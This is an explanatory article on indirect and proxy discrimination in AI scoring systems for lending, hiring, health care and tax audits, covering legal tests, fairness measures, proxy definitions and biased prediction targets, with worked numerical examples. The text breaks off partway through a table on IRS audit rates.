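# Indirect and Proxy Discrimination in AI Decision Systems and the Role of Human Oversight

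## Indirect discrimination, proxies and decision points

Organisations use AI systems to score, rank or recommend people for loans, jobs, benefits and bail. Such a system can disadvantage an ethnic group, women or older people even when nobody intends it and the system never receives ethnicity, sex or age as an input. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a bank that trains a system on twenty years of loan records. The records hold nothing about skin colour, but the system finds that people from one postcode often failed to repay, and it gives new applicants from that postcode a worse score. If the postcode correlates with ethnicity, the bank refuses one ethnic group more often than others.

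Ethnicity is a protected characteristic, like sex, age or disability. The law forbids basing certain decisions on such traits. Direct discrimination, which US law calls disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as the bank would if it refused applicants for being Black. Indirect discrimination means that a neutral-looking rule, like the postcode score, puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) explains that indirect discrimination does not require intent under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. A bank therefore can't defend itself by proving that it meant no harm, but it can by showing an objective and reasonable justification. The nearest US concept, disparate impact,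 is defined similarly. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, says in *Assessing Adverse Impact in Software, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence* that disparate impact occurs when a neutral test disproportionately excludes a group and is not both job related and consistent with business necessity.

The postcode in the bank's system is a proxy, meaning a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about a protected characteristic. Its proxy capacity is how well someone could infer ethnicity from it. Proxy use means that the score depends on the postcode. A bank that keeps postcodes only to send out statements holds data with proxy capacity but makes no proxy use of it. Proxy discrimination is disadvantage to a protected group that arises through a proxy, though writers disagree on whether the term requires intent, causation or only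 correlation.

An organisation can pick a proxy on purpose. A firm that wants to keep out an ethnic group can filter by postcode without mentioning ethnicity. This is a digital version of redlining, the old practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods. The US retailer Target reportedly used purchases of around 25 products to predict which customers were pregnant. Target wanted the prediction for advertising, but an employer could use a similar score to avoid hiring pregnant women.

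Proxy discrimination can also be inadvertent. The tutoring company Princeton Review charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for its online service depending on the customer's area, and journalists found that customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to get the higher prices, regardless of income. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks the company probably did not intend to discriminate and may have tested prices by neighbourhood and kept the prices people would pay. His 2018 study, which follows earlier work by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, describes six routes to discrimination, only one of which involves intent. The other five leave no instruction or memo, so the evidence has to come from the pattern of outcomes.

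### From past cases to a decision

A predictive model starts from past cases. Each record pairs some features of a person (income, debts, postcode) with the target variable, the quantity that the developer trains the model to predict, such as repayment. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes the ideal score as a kind of lookup table. For every combination of features $x$, the table holds the frequency of the outcome among people with that combination:

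$$r(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$$

Suppose 200 past borrowers had the same income band, level of debt and postcode, and 170 of them repaid. The next applicant who matches them scores 0.85. In practice, no lender has enough records to calculate a repayment rate for every combination of features, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. A learning algorithm therefore fits a function to the cases it has and uses it to estimate the missing rates. Either way, the score is based on how people with similar recorded features repaid, so neighbours' defaults lower the score of a careful borrower in a badly scored postcode.

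A score leads to a decision only once someone sets a threshold. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default costs it 4. Lending to an applicant whose chance of repaying is $p$ earns $p - 4(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8, so an applicant with 0.85 gets the loan and one with 0.75 does not. If a default cost only 1 unit, the threshold would fall to 0.5 and both would get it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system to decide about people, chooses how much each kind of mistake matters. The data do not determine this choice, which can change how many people in each group fall below the threshold.

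### Measuring a gap between groups

Five measures recur in the literature on group disadvantage. In the formulas, $A$ is the group a person belongs to, $\hat{Y}=1$ is a favourable decision, $Y=1$ means the person would repay or do the job well, and $S$ is the score.

The selection-rate ratio compares one group's rate of favourable decisions with that of the most successful group. If $q_a$ is the share of group $a$ that gets a favourable decision, and $q_b$ is the share of group $b$, which has the highest rate, then

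$$\text{selection-rate ratio} = \frac{q_a}{q_b}$$

If an employer selects 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 42 of 100 from another, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC and other US agencies, 1978) treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of "adverse impact", so this employer would have to justify its selection procedure.

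Demographic parity, which some authors call statistical parity, asks for equal rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

That is the same as a ratio of 1, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the legal test as statistical parity by another name. Others, such as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), report the gap as a difference, which is 18 percentage points in the example. The two measures can give quite different impressions. Selection rates of 6% and 4.2% also give a ratio of 0.70, but the difference is only 1.8 percentage points.

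A ratio of 0.70 does not prove discrimination. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines calls four-fifths a "rule of thumb" for directing enforcement, one that supports an initial inference and a request for more information. Chance is one reason for caution. In one of the document's examples, an employer hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, but the agencies would not act on four hires without further evidence. If 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 42 of 100 in the other were selected, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. With 30 of 50 against 21 of 50, the ratio is the same, but a gap that wide would arise by chance about seven times in a hundred.

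The four-fifths rule can also miss a real problem. The EEOC gives the example of an employer who rejects anyone with an arrest record, which excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold. Yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected this way, and the agencies would call that adverse impact if the figures came from national data. It is therefore a little worrying that computer science sometimes uses the threshold as a definition. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) lists a ratio of at least 0.8 as the formula for disparate impact, which makes a prompt for further questions look like a pass mark.

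In the US the rule is also losing its official standing. In June the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which writes legal opinions for the executive branch, told the EEOC that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the employment discrimination statute. The Justice Department said the Guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. The federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July. This has limited practical effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC's proposal to rescind the Guidelines went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review gave projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for it to take effect.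 Even if the Guidelines are rescinded, the ratio will remain a convenient way to describe a gap.

A gap can also come from differences in what people applied for. Conditional demographic parity allows for this by comparing only people who are alike on some legitimate feature $L$:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid L=l, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid L=l, A=b)$$

Suppose the same employer has two jobs and accepts 90% of applicants for the first and 30% for the second. In group $b$, 50 people apply for each job, and 45 plus 15 get in. In group $a$, 20 people apply for the first job and 80 for the second, and 18 plus 24 get in. The totals are still 60 and 42, but within each job the two groups have the same acceptance rate.

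Whether that clears the employer depends on why so few people in group $a$ applied for the easier job. If recruiters steered them away from it, comparing within jobs hides the steering. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the measure as one that lets a set of legitimate features affect the decision, but no formula can determine which features are legitimate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* raises the same difficulty with a related measure. If caste shapes who gets an education, controlling for education may disguise the discrimination it appears to remove.

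The remaining two measures bring in what people actually go on to do. Equal opportunity asks that those who would repay, or do the job well, have the same chance of a favourable decision whatever their group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$$

Equal opportunity can hold while demographic parity fails. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) points out that when base rates (the share of each group that has the outcome) differ, even a perfect predictor fails demographic parity. Suppose 70 of 100 people in one group would repay a loan, and 50 of 100 in the other. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those people, so the selection-rate ratio is 0.71 even though every creditworthy applicant is approved. The weakness of equal opportunity is that it treats the recorded outcome $Y$ as accurate, so where the record is skewed,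 the measure is skewed too.

Calibration asks that a given score mean the same thing in every group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid A=a, S=s) = P(Y=1 \mid A=b, S=s)$$

In the stricter version both sides also equal $s$, so that 80% of the people who score 0.8 repay. A lender who applies one threshold to everyone has good reason to want this, but a calibrated score can still violate equal opportunity. Suppose, as an invented example, that each group has 100 people, everyone scores either 0.8 or 0.2, both scores are accurate in both groups, and the lender approves only the people who score 0.8. In group $b$, 80 people have the high score, of whom 64 would repay, as would 4 of the 20 with the low score. In group $a$, 40 people have the high score, of whom 32 would repay, as would 12 of the other 60. The lender therefore rejects 4 of the 68 people who would repay in group $b$, or 6%, and 12 of the 44 in group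 $a$, or 27%.

The COMPAS program predicts for US courts whether a defendant will reoffend, and it does not take race as an input. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe, the company behind the program, disputed that it was unfair. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, the two sides disagreed mainly about which standard of fairness to apply, and statisticians have since indicated that when reoffending rates differ between groups, a calibrated score cannot also have equal error rates. The only exception is a score that predicts perfectly, which no court has. Someone therefore has to make a moral and legal choice about whether calibration or equal error rates matter more.

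### Where a person can still change the result

Group measures describe the outcome of a process that usually has several steps. A decision point is a step where a person's case is settled or sent onward and where someone could still change the result, and a loan application might pass through five of them.

| Decision point | What happens | In the lending case |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A rule or model removes people before any closer look | The website turns away anyone with less than a year at their address |
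| Scoring | A model gives each remaining person a number | The applicant scores 0.75 |
| Recommendation | Software turns the number into advice, a rank or a label | The screen shows "decline" |
| Final decision | A person or the software settles the case | A loan officer refuses the loan |
| Appeal | Someone looks again after a complaint | A second officer reopens the file |

Hiring works similarly. The EEOC gives the example of an employer who screens candidates with an application form, a first interview, a written test, a medical examination, a background check and an interview with a supervisor. It calls the combined effect of these steps the "total selection process". It measures the whole process first, then the individual steps if the whole shows adverse impact. Measuring the whole matters because small gaps multiply. If a group passes each of three successive steps at 0.9 times the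 rate of the best-placed group, every step satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.73, below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

Overall hiring figures can also hide a disparity at a single step. An automated screen may reject many qualified women while later interviews favour the women who remain, so that the final numbers look even. The EEOC would usually leave the individual steps alone in such a case, even though the women the screen rejected gain nothing from the others' success. There are listed exceptions, such as a requirement that courts had already found unrelated to the job.

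Each decision point can have one of three levels of human involvement. In the first, often called a human in the loop, a person decides every case after seeing the software's output. For example, a loan officer who sees "decline" can accept, change or reject that output. In the second, called a human on the loop, the software decides and a person monitors it, stepping in when something looks wrong. In the third, no person is involved, as when a bank's website refuses a loan automatically. Human oversight covers all the ways people monitor, correct or stop a system, from reviewing single files to checking group results.

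Human involvement can vary from one step of a decision process to the next. A company may truthfully say that a manager makes every hiring decision, even though screening software has already rejected most applicants without the manager seeing them. Even when a person is involved, Zuiderveen Borgesius warns, many risks are similar to those of fully automated decisions, because people may "rubber stamp" what the computer recommends. They may lack the time or skill to do otherwise, or prefer not to take responsibility themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough.

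Indirect discrimination is also hard to detect when reviewing single cases. A loan officer reading one file sees an income, a debt and a postcode, and the refusal may look sensible. The gap appears only across hundreds of files, so a person who monitors group results is better placed to notice it, provided the bank knows which group its applicants belong to. When no human is involved, it is left to the applicant to object. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that a customer turned down by the bank's website cannot see why, or tell whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women.

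## How a model rebuilds a protected characteristic from other data

Organisations that want to avoid discrimination often start by deleting race or sex from the training data, an approach computer scientists call blindness. The model then gives the same score to any two applicants who match in every other recorded detail. But race or sex can still influence the scores, because other columns usually carry some of the same information. Researchers call this overlap redundant encoding.

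In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) examine what it means for US employment law when criteria that predict good work also sort applicants by race or sex. They argue that, with enough variables, a model will take group membership into account as far as it is relevant to the prediction, even if no one supplies it as an input.

### Strong proxies and combinations of weak ones

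Some features almost identify a person's group on their own. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) uses US census figures in which about 93% of people with the surname Lopez are Hispanic. Smith is a much weaker clue, since 71% of Smiths are white and 23% are Black. An auditor who checks one feature at a time can find a proxy as strong as the surname Lopez.

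Proxies that combine several pieces of data are harder to spot than single ones. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, imagine a company discovering that 90% of people who drive a particular model of car, live in a particular postcode and were born from 1981 to 1987 have dark skin. The company could use this combination deliberately to hide discrimination. A learning algorithm could also arrive at it without anyone intending to discriminate, because it improves the predictions.

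Two features that reveal nothing about a protected characteristic separately can identify it exactly when combined. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people rent their homes and half own a car. In one group the renters own the cars, and in the other the homeowners do. Knowing only whether someone rents, or only whether they own a car, doesn't help predict their group, but knowing both determines it. In a milder, more realistic example from *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022), the language a family speaks at home is much better evidence that they are immigrants once you know which country the home is in.

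More often, a model infers the characteristic by combining many weak clues. In the standard textbook argument, many features each correlate slightly with the group and are otherwise independent of one another. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and each feature is a yes/no fact that is true of 55% of one group and 45% of the other. A guess based on one feature is right 55% of the time. A guess based on the majority of 101 such features is right about 84% of the time, and with 501 features, about 99% of the time.

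Real features overlap, though, and Cheng and colleagues tested how much that matters. They trained models to predict race from the health records of 5.2 million US patients who had reported theirs. The first model used only names and neighbourhoods, while the last used more than 1,200 features, including insurance plans, allergies, diagnoses and medical procedures. One of their accuracy measures is the chance that a model ranks a random member of a racial group above a random non-member, averaged over the groups, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Names and neighbourhoods alone gave 0.893, and adding all the other features raised this only to 0.907. Without names and neighbourhoods, the other features never did as well.

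So a large dataset does not automatically reveal race with near certainty, at least in health records, but names and neighbourhoods were already very informative, and most lenders and employers hold both. Other kinds of data may be more revealing than people expect. Cheng and colleagues cite research on Boston mortgage applications in which the ordinary inputs to credit pricing predicted race better than ZIP codes (US postcodes) did, so a lender that dropped only the ZIP codes would have kept the stronger proxy. They also cite a study of clinical notes in which models could often tell Black patients from white ones, scoring up to 0.83 on the same kind of measure, while more than 40 physicians who read the notes could not.

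### How an omitted characteristic changes the weight on a postcode

A proxy does not have to identify individuals reliably to shift the scores of a whole group. Suppose that the average default risk among a lender's applicants follows this rule:

$$E[Y \mid X, Z] = a + bX + cZ$$

Here $X$ is 1 for people who live inside a certain postcode and 0 for everyone else, and $Z$ is 1 for members of a protected group. If the lender leaves $Z$ out, the model can only use what $X$ reveals about it, which is the group's share of the people at each value of $X$. Call that share $e$ outside the postcode and $e + d$ inside, so that the average of $Z$ is $e + dX$. Substituting this for $Z$ gives

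$$E[Y \mid X] = a + bX + c(e + dX) = (a + ce) + (b + cd)X$$

The weight on the postcode has gone from $b$ to $b + cd$. Economists call the extra term omitted-variable bias.

For example, if the true risk is $0.05 + 0.02X + 0.10Z$, and 80% of residents inside the postcode and 20% of people outside belong to the group, then $d$ is 0.60 and $cd$ is 0.06. The model predicts a risk of 0.15 for everyone inside and 0.07 for everyone outside. Only 0.02 of that 0.08 gap comes from the postcode itself. The other 0.06 comes from the difference in risk between the groups, which is now included in the postcode's coefficient.

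| Applicant | True risk | Predicted risk | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member, inside | 0.17 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| Non-member, inside | 0.07 | 0.15 | +0.08 |
| Member, outside | 0.15 | 0.07 | −0.08 |
| Non-member, outside | 0.05 | 0.07 | +0.02 |

If the lender sets interest rates by predicted risk, it overcharges non-members, especially those who live inside the postcode, and undercharges members, especially those who live outside it.

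Members still pay more on average, even though the result above may look like the opposite of discrimination against them. Suppose 80 of 100 members live inside the postcode, compared with 20 of 100 non-members. The average predicted risk is 0.134 for members and 0.086 for non-members. Deleting $Z$ has reduced the gap from 0.112 to 0.048, but it would have been 0.012 if the postcode had counted only for its own 0.02. The other 0.036, three quarters of the remaining gap, comes from the group difference that the lender thought it had deleted.

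A threshold makes the effect starker. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.10, it refuses everyone inside the postcode, which means 80 of the 100 members and 20 of the 100 non-members. The selection-rate ratio is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The 20 non-members it refuses have a true risk of 0.07, while the 20 members it accepts have a true risk of 0.15. With $Z$ in the model, the lender would refuse all 100 members, so deleting $Z$ helps only the 20 who live outside the postcode.

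More records would not help, because they would only lead the model to 0.15 and 0.07 more precisely. The extra weight disappears only if $c$ or $d$ is zero, that is, if the group has the same risk as everyone else at a given postcode or is equally common inside and outside. (The lender can also correct the weight, if it knows who belongs to the group.) Nor does the result depend on the straight-line formula. In the ideal lookup table, leaving out $Z$ turns every entry into an average over members and non-members:

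$$P(Y=1 \mid X=x) = \sum_{z} P(Y=1 \mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z \mid X=x)$$

An entry moves towards the group's rate wherever the group makes up a larger share of the people in it. The "true" risk is the risk in the lender's records, and earlier discrimination may have contributed to it.

### When a model relies on proxies

Two law professors, Prince and Schwarcz, argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020) that a model will almost inevitably rely on proxies when the law withholds a characteristic that predicts the target and no neutral data capture that predictive power more directly. An algorithm gives weight to whatever reduces its prediction errors, so their description of AI systems as "seeking out" proxies is figurative. Once the characteristic is gone, features that correlate with it reduce prediction errors more than they did before. If the lender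 then removes the postcode too, the weight moves to the next best feature, which may be one that nobody would think to check.

How long a model keeps rebuilding a protected characteristic depends on why the characteristic predicts the target. Sometimes the characteristic causes the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease does. People with enough repeats of a certain DNA sequence in that gene will almost always develop the disease, and no other information improves the prediction. An insurer's model without access to the genetic test would give weight to family history or visits to a support group's website. Prince and Schwarcz call this causal proxy discrimination. Better neutral data will not end it, because nothing predicts the disease more directly than the gene.

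The term "opaque proxy discrimination" describes cases where a protected characteristic stands in for something that nobody can yet measure well. Girls tend to drive more safely than boys, so sex predicts car insurance claims as long as insurers have no good measure of careful driving. As more cars carry devices that record sudden stops, a model can use those records instead of proxies for sex.

Indirect proxy discrimination arises when the real cause of the predicted outcome is easy to measure but missing from the data. Suppose a job requires height, the application form does not ask for it, and the law forbids using sex. A model might then use applicants' Netflix viewing as a proxy for sex, and through sex for height. Adding height to the form and retraining the model with it would make this proxy unnecessary.

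Most real cases are a mixture. Women live longer than men partly because of hormones and lower rates of smoking, and perhaps partly because of social roles that are hard to measure. Adding smoking to a life insurer's model would therefore reduce, but not eliminate, the model's reliance on proxies for sex. Prince and Schwarcz concede that it is immensely difficult in practice to tell how much a given model relies on such proxies.

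Their argument also depends on the remaining data containing good proxies, which they mostly take for granted. The health records suggest that this varies. A thousand medical and administrative features added little information about race beyond what names and neighbourhoods provided, and even names and neighbourhoods worked better for some groups than others. Using these alone, the model of Cheng and colleagues correctly identified 72% of Asian patients but only 7% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. "Almost inevitable" seems right for race when a lender holds names and addresses, but it is less convincing for a characteristic with few proxies in the available data.

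Better data can end proxy discrimination and still widen the gap in predicted risk between groups, as the postcode example shows. Suppose the whole group difference in default risk comes from savings. Low savings add 0.20 to anyone's risk, and 70% of members but only 20% of non-members have low savings, wherever they live, which reproduces the group difference of 0.10. If the lender now adds savings to the model, the weight on the postcode falls from 0.08 back to 0.02, and the proxy discrimination ends. Individual predictions also improve, because a member with good savings is no longer rated as riskier on account of other people's defaults. But the average gap between the groups rises from 0.048 to 0.112, because the savings data measure directly what the postcode captured only in part. A lender that wants to stop using postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity should therefore collect the savings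 data, but doing so will make decisions for the two groups less similar.

### Competing definitions of proxy discrimination

Whether the lender's model discriminates by proxy at each of these stages depends on the definition of proxy discrimination. The broadest definitions require only a correlation between a feature and a protected characteristic. Tschantz objects that a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant would then be a proxy for race, because the variant correlates with race. Yet doctors use the test to predict sickle-cell anaemia, and it is far more closely related to the disease than race is. The strength of a correlation also depends on the area measured. It could be strong in the US as a whole, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, adds that there is no obvious point at which a correlation becomes worrisome, or at which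 a feature is relevant enough to justify using it anyway.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, require both association and influence. They treat the model as a program and split it into an intermediate calculation, with result $U$, and the rest of the program, which takes $U$ as an input. They then ask how closely $U$ matches the protected characteristic $Z$:

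$$d(U,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(U \mid Z) + H(Z \mid U)}{H(U,Z)}$$

$H(U \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $U$ that remains when $Z$ is known, and $H(U,Z)$ is the uncertainty about the pair. The measure is 1 if $U$ and $Z$ each determine the other exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. Influence is the probability that the decision about a randomly chosen person would change if the program used another randomly chosen person's $U$ instead. Proxy use occurs when both the measure and the influence exceed chosen thresholds.

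Splitting the program can expose proxies that a comparison of outcomes would miss. In one of the paper's examples, a bank uses ZIP codes that match race and each applicant's recorded interest in a loan. It accepts only the very interested applicants in the mainly white ZIP codes and does the reverse in the mainly Black ones. If half of each group is very interested, both groups have an acceptance rate of 50% and the selection-rate ratio is 1, even though the bank refuses every very interested Black applicant. The step that sorts ZIP codes has an association of 1 with race, and its influence is 0.5 if the groups are equally large. By contrast, a bank that accepts applicants from one mainly white and one mainly Black ZIP code makes no proxy use of race, because that choice of ZIP codes is unrelated to race.

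Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use based only on the relation between inputs and outputs can meet four requirements that they consider natural. One is that replacing an input with a perfect predictor of it should not change the finding of proxy use. Another is that a model has no proxy use if its inputs are independent of the protected characteristic. They therefore define proxy use in terms of the program's code, so an auditor needs access to the code, and the finding can depend on how someone wrote it. They do not count every proxy use as discrimination, and they leave a human expert to decide whether a particular use is acceptable, for instance because of business necessity.

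Kilbertus and colleagues, whose work Tschantz analyses, start instead from a diagram of causes. A proxy is something that lies downstream of the protected characteristic in the diagram and that someone has chosen to label as a proxy. Ethnicity may affect where people can live, for example, and so their postcode. There is potential proxy discrimination if a path leads from the proxy to the prediction. There is actual proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to different values changes the prediction:

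$$P(\hat{Y}=y \mid do(P=p)) \neq P(\hat{Y}=y \mid do(P=p'))$$

The $do$ means that an experimenter changes the proxy $P$, along with whatever depends on it, rather than comparing people who already differ. Tschantz points out that some useful proxies lie on no such path. An employer who wants to avoid workers with high medical costs might ask whether applicants are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both that willingness and low medical costs, but neither causes the other, so a rule limited to downstream variables would miss this proxy.

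Prince and Schwarcz ask more narrowly why a feature helps a model predict. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Many members probably have a family history of those cancers. If the insurer could include genetic risk in the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so membership is a proxy for genes. It is not a proxy for race, because it would probably still predict claims just as well if the model included race. The higher prices still fall mostly on Black customers, and Prince and Schwarcz classify this racial disparity as disparate impact but not proxy discrimination.

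The philosophers Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, think that questions of this kind have the wrong starting point. On their structural view of racism, what matters is whether a practice adds to or reduces an existing racial hierarchy. Their main target is the use of equal rates between groups as the test of fairness, but the objection also applies to definitions based on association and influence. Such definitions treat the correlation between postcode and race as a fact about the data and leave out the segregation that produced it. The drawback of the structural view is that nobody can determine whether a model discriminates just by inspecting it. The same program could be discriminatory in one city and harmless in another, and people who disagree about its social effects will disagree about whether it discriminates.

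Kassam and Marino discuss a case that fits some of these definitions but not others. An employer's model marks down applicants who live far from the workplace. Suppose long commutes make people of every race equally likely to quit, and that Black applicants live farther away because housing discrimination kept their families out of nearby districts.

| Definition | Is it proxy discrimination? |
|---|---|
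| Datta and colleagues | Yes, if distance matches race closely enough to pass the threshold, affects enough decisions, and an expert finds the use unacceptable |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Yes, if someone labels distance a proxy, since race affects distance through housing and distance changes the score |
| Prince and Schwarcz | No, because distance would predict quitting just as well if the model included race |
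| Kassam and Marino | Yes, if the model turns exclusion from housing into exclusion from jobs |

Tschantz compares most of the technical definitions of proxy discrimination and finds no set of conditions that is clearly both necessary and sufficient. The term fits better as more of the conditions hold and as they hold more strongly. Tschantz warns that any attempt to make it exact will either be artificially narrow or rule out almost all classification. An auditor who clears a hiring model of proxy discrimination therefore needs to name the definition used, since the commuting model passes one of these four and can fail the other three.

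## How the choice of target, labels and training data disadvantages groups

The choice of what a model predicts can disadvantage a group even when every input is accurate and relevant. An employer wants good employees, but "good" can't be measured directly, so the developer picks something measurable instead. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that counts employees as good if they are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live farther from work, traffic jams and unreliable trains will make them late more often. A model that predicts lateness perfectly will then rank them lower, even if they do the rest of the job better than their colleagues.

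### A health programme that predicted spending

The best-known real case comes from US health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The study used the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

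The algorithm did not use race as an input. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical spending in the next, and the hospital treated high predicted spending as a sign of high need. At the 97th percentile of predicted spending, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same predicted spending.

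The gap arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients who were just as ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, namely barriers that come with poverty, such as lack of transport, low trust in medical care, and discrimination by those who provide it.

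The paper's abstract states that remedying the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation and does not measure the effect of choosing a better target. The researchers compared white patients just above the 97th percentile with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. No hospital could select patients this way in advance, because the swaps rely on health records from the following year. The 46.5% is a share of the patients automatically put forward, not of those who enrolled.

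Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect of the target by training three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
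| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that a target combining health and cost reduced the measured bias by 84%.

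The doctors who made the final decisions did little to change the share of Black patients enrolled. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%.

### Why an accuracy check misses the fault

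The scores were roughly calibrated for spending among both Black and white patients, so a hospital that checked them against actual spending would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

A little algebra explains how this can happen. Let $N$ be the cost of the care a patient needs and $U$ the cost of the care they need but go without, so that recorded spending is $C = N - U$. If people with the same score $S$ have the same average spending whatever their group $A$, then

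$$E[N \mid S=s, A=a] - E[N \mid S=s, A=b] = E[U \mid S=s, A=a] - E[U \mid S=s, A=b]$$

At any given score, the difference in need between the groups equals the difference in unmet need. Suppose patients with a certain score cost $8,000 on average in both groups, but group $a$ goes without $2,000 of care and group $b$ without $200. Their needs are then $10,000 and $8,200. The accuracy check uses only $C$, which is the same for both groups, so it cannot detect the $1,800 difference. More data or a better algorithm would only make the predictions of $C$ more precise.

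Finding a fault in the target takes evidence from outside it, such as the blood tests that Obermeyer and colleagues used. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes a similar point about standard validity checks. Cost would have passed them because it is reliable and well measured.

### Health algorithms since 2019

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Among those hospitals, the share that evaluated all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024, and 74% evaluated at least some. These figures are self-reported, and a hospital could truthfully have reported evaluating a cost model for bias even if it compared the model's predictions only with costs.

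*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a tool for choosing a target, and tests it on the same health-cost problem. With data on only 1,024 patients, AEquity could identify which of three outcomes would produce the least bias. The tool depends on someone having recorded a better outcome than cost.

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, still uses predicted spending to set payments to health plans. According to Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, its risk adjustment formula predicts each person's spending from historical data, which can perpetuate disparities in access to care, and more than $450 billion a year depends on the formula.

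A 2024 US federal rule prohibits health providers from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. A court later struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions, but the health department announced in June that the core protections remain in effect (HHS, 2026).

### Choosing which tax errors to look for

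A target can disadvantage a group even if it measures exactly what the organisation wants. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, but *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The researchers inferred race from names and neighbourhoods and mainly studied returns for 2014.

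Much of the gap was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. The IRS's main programme for auditing them targets overclaimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. Elzayn and colleagues trained one model to predict overclaimed credits and another to predict all unpaid tax, then simulated the audits that would result from each.

| Basis for choosing whom to audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
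|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
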